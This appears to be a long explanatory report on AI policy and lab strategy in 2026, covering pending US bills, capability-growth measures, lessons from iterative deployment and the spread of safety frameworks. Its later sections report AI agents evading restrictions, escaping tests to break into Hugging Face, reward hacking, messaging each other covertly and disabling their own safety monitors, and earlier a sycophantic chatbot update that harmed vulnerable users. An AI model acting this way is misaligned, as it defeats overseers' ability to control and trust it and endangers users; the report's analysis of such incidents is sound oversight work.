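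Congress has worked on AI legislation but has not decided anything. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Later proposals are tougher. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

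Of the three bills, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model, putting the administration's informal practice into law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one with a Republican backer, is the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models unintentionally harm third parties. It would also let CAISI, which began as a testing body with no power over anyone, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

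None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which is a big change from 2025 and even from July 2026. That month, the sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards to avoid rules that differ from state to state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028, more than five and a half years after ChatGPT's release. Democrats will control Congress from January, but they would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised to "never stifle the growth"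 of AI.

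## Did AI capabilities grow gradually?

Whether a law like the SAFE AI Act would come soon enough depends on how capable AI becomes in the meantime. The labs' case for gradual release also depends on how quickly AI improves, because people can use what they learn from one model only if the next is not too different.

"Gradual" can mean that progress comes without sudden jumps, that it is slow, or that outsiders can predict it. Progress can be smooth and predictable but still so fast that people have little time to respond.

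### Slow, continuous or predictable?

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed the best-known test of how fast AI would take off beyond human level. He defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate of around 3%, so even a slow takeoff would transform the economy faster than anything before it. No such growth had occurred by December 2026, and the evidence so far covers only the period before any takeoff.

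Forecasters call progress continuous if new results fall close to the trend in earlier results. In early 2025, OpenAI wrote that it now expected AGI to arrive through continuous progress rather than in one sudden moment. On the same page, it said it expected that within a few years AI would begin making the world "more different from today's world than today's is from the 1500s". In March, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, whose author did not speak for the whole institute. The response objected that OpenAI had left the speed of progress open and seemed to be using "continuous" as if it meant slow. It also argued that a predictable process is no safer if "the thing you can predict is that the situation will be insane".

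Progress without sudden jumps helps researchers, who can test a safety method on one model and reasonably hope that it will work on the next, but it does little to help a legislature that needs three years to pass a law.

Google DeepMind made a more careful claim in its April 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which listed "approximate continuity" among its assumptions. This meant that general capabilities would not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort rose gradually. Because the assumption ties progress to inputs rather than to time, it would still allow capabilities to grow explosively if AI systems took over the research and the effort going into it grew explosively.

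### How to measure ability

AI researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A single benchmark soon stops being useful, because weak models all score close to zero and strong ones close to 100%. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gets around this by combining about 40 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

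The method resembles the one used for chess ratings. Each model has an ability θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty b and a slope a, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), so a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a much stronger one almost 100%. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once, which lets it compare two models that never took the same test. On the resulting scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is rated 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) is rated 150.

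METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a more intuitive measure, the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires skilled professionals and times them on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how their chance of success falls as tasks take humans longer. The 50% time horizon is the human task time at which an agent has a 50% chance of success.

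A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and the agent usually finishes much sooner. The agent's success rate also varies from task to task, rather than being 50% on every one. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, successive models could do longer and longer tasks. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. That rose to four minutes with GPT-4, 40 minutes with the reasoning model o1 in December 2024, and three hours with GPT-5.

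### One jump and a steeper slope

Both measures rose faster after 2024 than before.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace |
|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score, December 2021 to December 2025 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year from April 2024 |
| Best ECI score by type of model, March 2023 to June 2026 | 6 points a year for models without reasoning | 14 points a year for reasoning models |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Doubling about every 7 months | Doubling about every 3.5 to 4 months since 2024 |

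A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year (2^(12/7)). The factor is 8 if it doubles every four months, and nearly 11 if it doubles every three and a half. After two years, a one-hour horizon would reach about 11 hours on the seven-month trend and 64 hours on the four-month trend.

The date of the change is uncertain. Epoch AI fitted a line with a single bend to the best ECI scores. The best fit bends on 8 April 2024, but the 90% range runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The later slope could be 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. OpenAI's first reasoning models could still have caused the change, even though OpenAI released them in September 2024, after that whole range. Epoch AI required the two halves of the line to meet, and such a line can only approximate a sudden jump by starting to climb faster before it.

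Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) also allowed for a break. It compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML. A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, so Epoch AI fitted each curve to only the earlier results and checked how well it predicted the next six months. It then added one more result and repeated the test.

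Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. There was a one-off jump between the lines, and the slope was two to three times steeper after it. Several other curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the data don't show whether the new pace is steady or keeps increasing.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggested that the labs had not trained their models for such conditions. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in the trend.

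The jump in capabilities when reasoning models arrived was real but fairly small. In Epoch AI's update with data from September 2026, the trend line for reasoning models starts almost five points above the older trend line on the day the first of them came out. That is about nine months of progress at the older pace. The full version of o1 then raised the record by another six points in December 2024. After that, no model up to June 2026 beat the previous record by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at the new pace.

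After the 2024 jump, DeepMind published its assumption that AI capabilities would grow gradually. That assumption has been **borne out** so far on the public index. Even the 2024 jump was far from the scenario that most worried safety researchers, in which an uncontrollable system follows a harmless one almost overnight.

Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, may be an exception. On Anthropic's own version of the index, it scored roughly eight points above the company's best model from two months earlier. Anthropic found that its rate of improvement on the index had increased 1.9-fold if it dated the speedup from Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3-fold if it dated it from Opus 4.6, the next model in the series. An estimate that changes this much when the starting point moves by one model is weak evidence. The public index, which excludes Mythos, shows no such jump that spring.

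### What the measures leave out

The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for successful attempts, works best on such tasks, and the labs also targeted these areas. The agreement among the three measures is therefore weaker evidence of a general acceleration than it seems, and progress in areas such as writing or legal judgement may not have sped up as much.

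METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work. The agents it tested did worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. In May 2026 METR warned that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that hard, so the metric became imprecise for the most capable models.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic objection. Nobody knows whether a step from 130 to 135 on a capability index is as large as one from 150 to 155, whereas a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature. On a different scale, steady growth could look like a surge or a slowdown. Lewis is right that this makes claims such as "twice as fast" partly a matter of convention. The objection matters less for forecasting, because a forecaster who used earlier ECI scores to predict later ones was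 wrong after September 2024 regardless of how much capability each point represents.

### Could outsiders see it coming?

Extending the older models' trend line to June 2026 gives an expected best score of about 144. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, about three years ahead of the trend. The new trend line was as straight as the old one, so outsiders could have predicted the pace well once they noticed the change, but they had no trend from which to predict the change itself.

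Loss, the labs' favourite forecasting tool, would not have helped. It measures how badly a language model predicts text, which the model learns to do in a first stage of training called pretraining. Anthropic's 2023 forecast rested on scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as computing power grows. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss takes no account of the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, which produced much of the improvement in reasoning models.

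The pace of progress surprised specialists too. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra called her month-old forecast much too conservative.

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it". Superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most, and he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but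 they reached 94% by September.

The company leaders' predictions were closest on this count, which supports their claim to have seen the technology coming. The result gives less support to their strategy, which relied on governments learning from each release what to expect from the next. If professional forecasters could not do this with the same public models, legislators were unlikely to.

### Does an early start prevent a jump?

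Altman's case for reaching AGI early relied partly on the compute overhang, unused computing power that would let capabilities jump once someone used it. If every lab stopped training for two years while the supply of AI chips kept growing fourfold a year, the first lab to resume could use 16 times as much computing power as before, and nobody would have seen the models in between. If the labs never stopped, the same growth would come in smaller steps. Defenders of the argument add, much as Alexander did, that a year with nearly human-level models is worth more than a year with weak ones.

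Altman's argument assumes that chips pile up whether or not the labs buy them. But chipmakers expand production because AI companies pay them to, and the labs have tried to increase the supply as fast as they can. In January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres. If the chip supply would only have doubled in two years without that demand, the same pause would have left a twofold overhang instead of a sixteenfold one. The figures are made up, but they illustrate how much of the danger the labs create themselves. Altman's argument is stronger today than when he made it, because the data centres now exist and would remain during a pause.

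Altman's argument also treats computing power as the main source of progress. But in December 2026 Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, clarified that this count included reinforcement learning. Most of these models would have fallen below the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order, which was also 10^26 operations.

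This is much less computing than Anthropic expected. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. From there, the thousandfold growth over five years that Anthropic forecast in March 2023 would put the largest models at about 1.3 × 10^27 after three years. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a tenth of that, though some of the others may have used more. Using more computing than a rival did not guarantee a better model. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, xAI's Grok 4 took over seven times as much as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher.

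Better algorithms also create an overhang. According to Epoch AI, the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year, so the chips already in data centres can do more each year. Racing does not use up this overhang, because labs that race also keep finding better algorithms. The jump of September 2024 looks like an example. The labs were already building as fast as they could, but they found a better way to use the chips they had and gained nine months of progress at once. The jump might have been bigger after a long pause, but a pause that also stopped research on algorithms would have left fewer discoveries to apply when training resumed.

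Chips and algorithms are hard to separate completely. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a new design that makes a small model only 1.1 times as efficient but a large one 4 times as efficient. Without large computers, researchers would gain little from such a design and wouldn't notice how good it was. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and Kaplan still ranked computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

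Anthropic's forecast that more computing power would keep bringing predictable gains is therefore **partly borne out**. General capability kept rising, and faster than the earlier trend suggested, but algorithms seem to have contributed more than Anthropic said in 2023. Altman's claim that an early start makes for a slower takeoff is **not yet tested**, since takeoff has not happened. The overhang argument for it looks weak, because the labs have enlarged both kinds of overhang since 2023.

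### A fast finish?

In 2023 OpenAI also expected the last stages to go quickly, because an AGI might speed up its own development. AI systems short of AGI have already begun to speed up AI development. In spring 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025.

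Research doesn't speed up as much as coding does, because someone still has to choose the experiments and interpret the results. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the eightfold increase in code implied Anthropic's researchers got more than twice as much done. This assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at around twice its previous pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since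 October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. But readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

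Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 a year up to Fable 5 in June 2026. That is 1.7 times as fast, which is close to METR's figure. With so few models, the result depends heavily on which ones the comparison starts and ends with. Over the same two periods, the best score from any company sped up much less, from about 15 points a year to about 18, so part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with OpenAI.

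If METR is right about Anthropic, the company's researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Capabilities depend on training compute and algorithms, and the growth in compute did not speed up. Doubling the overall pace would therefore require algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times.

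Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain and warns that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that METR gave AI too much of the credit. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a lab expands both by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, so AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to 44% (55% of 80%). On this account, governments could slow the rest by limiting the chips that labs use for experiments. The objection is a good one, although AI made the extra chips worth buying by giving researchers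 more ideas to test.

In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario "AI 2027", wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. Previously, even the group's author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The group relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up one lab's research, so its update adds little independent evidence.

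OpenAI's forecast of rapid progress in the final stage is **not yet tested**, but the cause it named is already having an effect. This is a problem for gradual release as a way to show the public what is coming, because trying each new Claude model doesn't show people how quickly Anthropic is building the next one. METR needed eleven weeks inside the company to find out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the models of July 2026 had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

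## Did step-by-step release teach developers and society what was promised?

Iterative deployment relies on two claims about what people learn from using released models. Developers are supposed to find faults that their tests missed, and the public and its institutions are supposed to adapt while mistakes still do little harm. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, whose chatbot reached far more people than its rivals' did.

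### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT that month, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. When somebody mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

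During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores its chatbots' responses with several reward signals. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal probably pushed the model towards flattery. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

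The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. These users liked the update and were more likely to come back every day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, although Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand felt that something was off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and launched the update.

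Accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI's staff had already noticed most of what the company learned about the model from the release, and the main lesson for managers was to listen to them.

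Users complained right away. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy and promised to announce small updates and to block launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when its metrics looked good. When OpenAI tried out GPT-5 on live traffic that summer, it found that sycophancy had fallen by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. Iterative deployment worked here much as OpenAI had said it would, though a better test could have caught the fault before release.

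### The harm that users didn't report

The late-March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Altman admitted that "the last couple of" updates had the problem. But OpenAI did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding, so hundreds of millions of people went back to it. OpenAI did not release a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. One was Adam Raine, a California teenager who began talking to the chatbot about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. By February 2026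 the company faced eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026).

User complaints readily show when a chatbot is annoying, but they are much less likely to show when it has convinced someone of a delusion, because that person may be delighted with it. The Times described a recruiter in Toronto who had no reason to press thumbs-down, because ChatGPT had told him that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. This difference in complaints probably explains why OpenAI withdrew the most absurd version within days but took months to replace the milder one.

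OpenAI has since tried a less obvious signal, a decline in the user's mood. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using AI models to read conversations in which this happened. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models, and users seemed not to have noticed some of the breaches. The method improves on waiting for complaints, but it would be poor at catching cases where a user gets happier as a delusion grows.

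OpenAI also had an early warning that it failed to use. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, the companion app Replika ran on one of its models, and many users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI and Replika parted ways. Some of the later harm, Krueger told the Times, "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI had thus learned the right lesson from a weak system five years early, when it was a small research company. It then became a consumer business and hired thousands of new people.

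By October 2025, OpenAI was measuring the problem. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) with head counts that The Decoder calculated based on 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Fall in undesired responses, GPT-4o to updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
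| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% |

These people showed signs of distress, but ChatGPT didn't necessarily cause it, since mental illness is common in any large population. The last column comes from clinicians who compared the models' answers in difficult conversations. They agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, but the improvement still looks real. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models.

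The same month, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" because the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had already brought GPT-4o back for paying customers who missed it. It retired the model only in February 2026, when some of those customers began building their own versions. The Decoder reported that Altman called GPT-4o a model "that some users really love" and said it was harming others. Releasing its models taught OpenAI how to make a safer product and showed that some customers preferred the old one.

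### Looking for criminals

Developers have a better record of learning about deliberate misuse. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced they had closed accounts belonging to hackers linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, who had mostly used the models for routine work such as translation and fixing code. OpenAI began reporting regularly on propaganda campaigns that May, and Anthropic started publishing similar reports in 2025.

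The reports led to closed accounts, new automatic detectors, and warnings to victims and the authorities. They also gave the public an early view of how misuse was changing. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. Less than two years earlier, the typical case had been a hacker asking for help with a script. Laboratory tests alone could not have revealed this change, because it depends on what criminals and spies choose to do.

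A lab sees only its own customers, though, and nobody monitors what people do with an open model on their own computers. Labs also mostly find the problems they look for. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material. They were not yet looking for users in distress, so they missed the harm that the product was doing to ordinary users.

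### What did the public learn?

People heard about ChatGPT quickly but adopted it more slowly. The Pew Research Center found that 34% of American adults had ever used it by June 2025, about twice the share two years earlier. Worry spread sooner, and in Pew's surveys the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, then was 50% in June 2025. The first wave of publicity seems to have changed people's attitudes more than the next two years of major improvements in the models did.

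People can also be concerned about AI without understanding it. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) observed that "most of the world still thinks about AI as chatbots and better search", and called the gap between how people use AI and what it can do "immense". This is awkward for OpenAI, which had spent three years releasing models partly so that people would keep up. Using a chatbot to write emails teaches people little about what else AI can do.

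Courts, parents and journalists did much of the adapting to chatbots' risks for minors, and they could start only after someone had been hurt. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a companion chatbot from Character.AI. She sued the company that October, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats in November 2025, 21 months after his death. OpenAI moved faster, announcing stronger protections for teenagers within about a week of the Raine lawsuit and starting to send some conversations with distressed users to its more careful reasoning models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). California also passed a law on companion chatbots in autumn 2025.

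Altman had expected people to discover what goes wrong "while the stakes are relatively low". The stakes were low compared with a global catastrophe, but even weak models can have high stakes when many people use them. If a product has 800 million users, a fault that affects one in a thousand affects 800,000 people. The forecast that society would adapt is **partly borne out**. Institutions responded to familiar kinds of harm, though usually late, while most people's understanding of AI fell further behind the technology.

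### Do the lessons carry over to stronger systems?

Trial and error works if developers notice a failure, survive it and then face something similar. Critics of iterative deployment doubt that these conditions will hold for very capable AI. When a chatbot calls a bad business idea promising, such as a soggy cereal cafe, the failure is easy to see. A much stronger system might recognise when people are testing it, behave well, and cause trouble only when nobody can stop it. The lessons developers learned from years of fixing chatbots would then apply only to chatbots, and would give them false confidence about other systems.

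OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones, but it argues that progress is continuous enough for most lessons to apply. The AI agents of 2026, which can work alone for hours or days, are an early test of that claim.

That spring, OpenAI let some employees use a new long-running model. It kept working where earlier models had stopped, and sometimes worked around its restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the existing tests had missed this, partly because each step could look acceptable even when the sequence as a whole did not. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows an entire task. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards missed only minor misbehaviour. OpenAI concluded that the experience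 had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

Step-by-step release taught developers what was promised, but the lessons came from a small, monitored trial inside the company that did not involve the public. That trial was closer to Hassabis's idea of pausing to study a system than to the launch of ChatGPT.

OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the same day its investigators connected the company's own agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents had escaped from tests that OpenAI ran without the monitors it used on much of its other work and without the safeguards in its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. In a separate test, running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions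 and software reduced its tendency to attack infrastructure, in the best case by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI made these estimates about its own tools and with hindsight, so they are probably generous. If they are even roughly right, the lessons from its products did carry over to a stronger model, but OpenAI had not applied them to these tests.

The lesson about rewards carried over less well. In 2025, OpenAI found that a model rewarded for pleasing users learns to flatter them. In 2026, automatic graders sometimes rewarded agents that had cheated, and the agents cheated more as training went on. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explained the break-in this way, and OpenAI's own investigation also found that training had reinforced cheating. Both times, the company had rewarded a stand-in for what it wanted,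 and adding a test for flattery did not keep it from repeating the mistake in another form.

Some of the behaviour was new. Agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to exchange messages, and some adopted goals that other agents had passed to them. Experience with a chatbot that talks to one person at a time could hardly have prepared OpenAI for this.

OpenAI was also much slower to notice the agent incidents. Users spotted the flattery within a day or two, whereas most of the 19 agent incidents that OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October happened in May or June and came to light months later. Models in training and testing have no customers who could complain. Outsiders found some traces of the incidents on websites that the agents had used without permission (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said that the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases. A lab's count of incidents therefore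 depends partly on how open it is about them. Of the 24 public cases in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models.

The evidence **partly supports** the claim that developers learn from each release how to handle the next. They learned quickly about faults that users could see and turned many of them into lasting tests, but they learned more slowly about harm that users enjoyed or never saw. They also sometimes failed to apply what they knew. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing its long-running model and describing the problems openly, but objected that it was reducing the number of incidents without fixing the tendency that caused them.

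OpenAI tightened its monitoring after the break-in. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that in early October two of the company's agents disabled or weakened the systems meant to monitor them, and that OpenAI did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

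## Did competitors adopt safety practices and keep to them?

Other labs were much better at adopting Anthropic's safety practices than at keeping to them when a launch was near. Anthropic had hoped for a race to the top, in which labs would learn from their competitors, but this could make AI safer only if the other labs both adopted the practices and kept to them.

### What the frameworks have in common

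Anthropic most wanted other labs to copy its safety framework. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. Under the version introduced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. It tests new models against two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches "High", and must also have them during development if the model reaches "Critical". A group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

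A model counts as High in biology if it gives real help to "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" who wants to make a known biological weapon. Anthropic's policy has an almost identical threshold, for models that could significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds".

By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models and some kind of oversight. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Nine set capability thresholds. Eight, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, give conditions for halting development, but xAI's does not.

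A safety framework can cover the right topics and still set weak requirements. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 used a test called MASK, which checks whether a model will contradict what it believes when put under pressure. xAI would accept any model that was dishonest less than half the time on this test.

| First published | Framework | Nearest government event |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Six weeks before the Bletchley summit |
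| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Six weeks after Bletchley |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Days before the Seoul summit |
| February 2025 | Frontier frameworks from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and a draft from xAI | The Paris summit, the deadline set at Seoul |

### Why did the others follow?

In its 2026 review, Anthropic wrote that its policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the first two competitors to follow it, to adopt "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months. The timing fits well for OpenAI, which said in late October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, that it was writing such a policy, and published one in December. It fits less well for Google DeepMind, which took eight months.

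But the idea came from METR, which introduced it in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to try it. METR's staff had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, so OpenAI could have heard the proposal directly from them. Two companies with a common adviser would also end up with similar texts, so the similar wording of the two biology thresholds doesn't show that OpenAI got the idea from Anthropic.

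Before the Bletchley summit, the British government also asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies, and OpenAI announced its plans in the week before the summit opened. Any company that wanted to look responsible that autumn therefore had a reason to publish a policy, regardless of what Anthropic did.

The evidence is much clearer for the later frameworks, which a deadline explains far better than Anthropic's example does. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris. Only three of the sixteen original signatories had released detailed policies before making that promise, according to METR's first comparison in August 2024. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon then published theirs in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, and xAI released a draft. By then, Anthropic's example was seventeen months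 old.

Staff who change employers could also carry ideas between labs, but there is little sign that this spread the frameworks. The best-known moves were in the wrong direction to explain it. Leike, for instance, left OpenAI for Anthropic in May 2024, after OpenAI had published its policy. The first head of OpenAI's preparedness team came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, not from a rival lab.

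Anthropic still deserves some credit for the 2025 frameworks, because the Seoul commitments covered roughly what its policy already contained, including thresholds and a plan for models that crossed them. It's easier for governments to demand what a company has already shown is possible. Anthropic had hoped to influence competitors in this way, among others, but it needed governments to put pressure on them.

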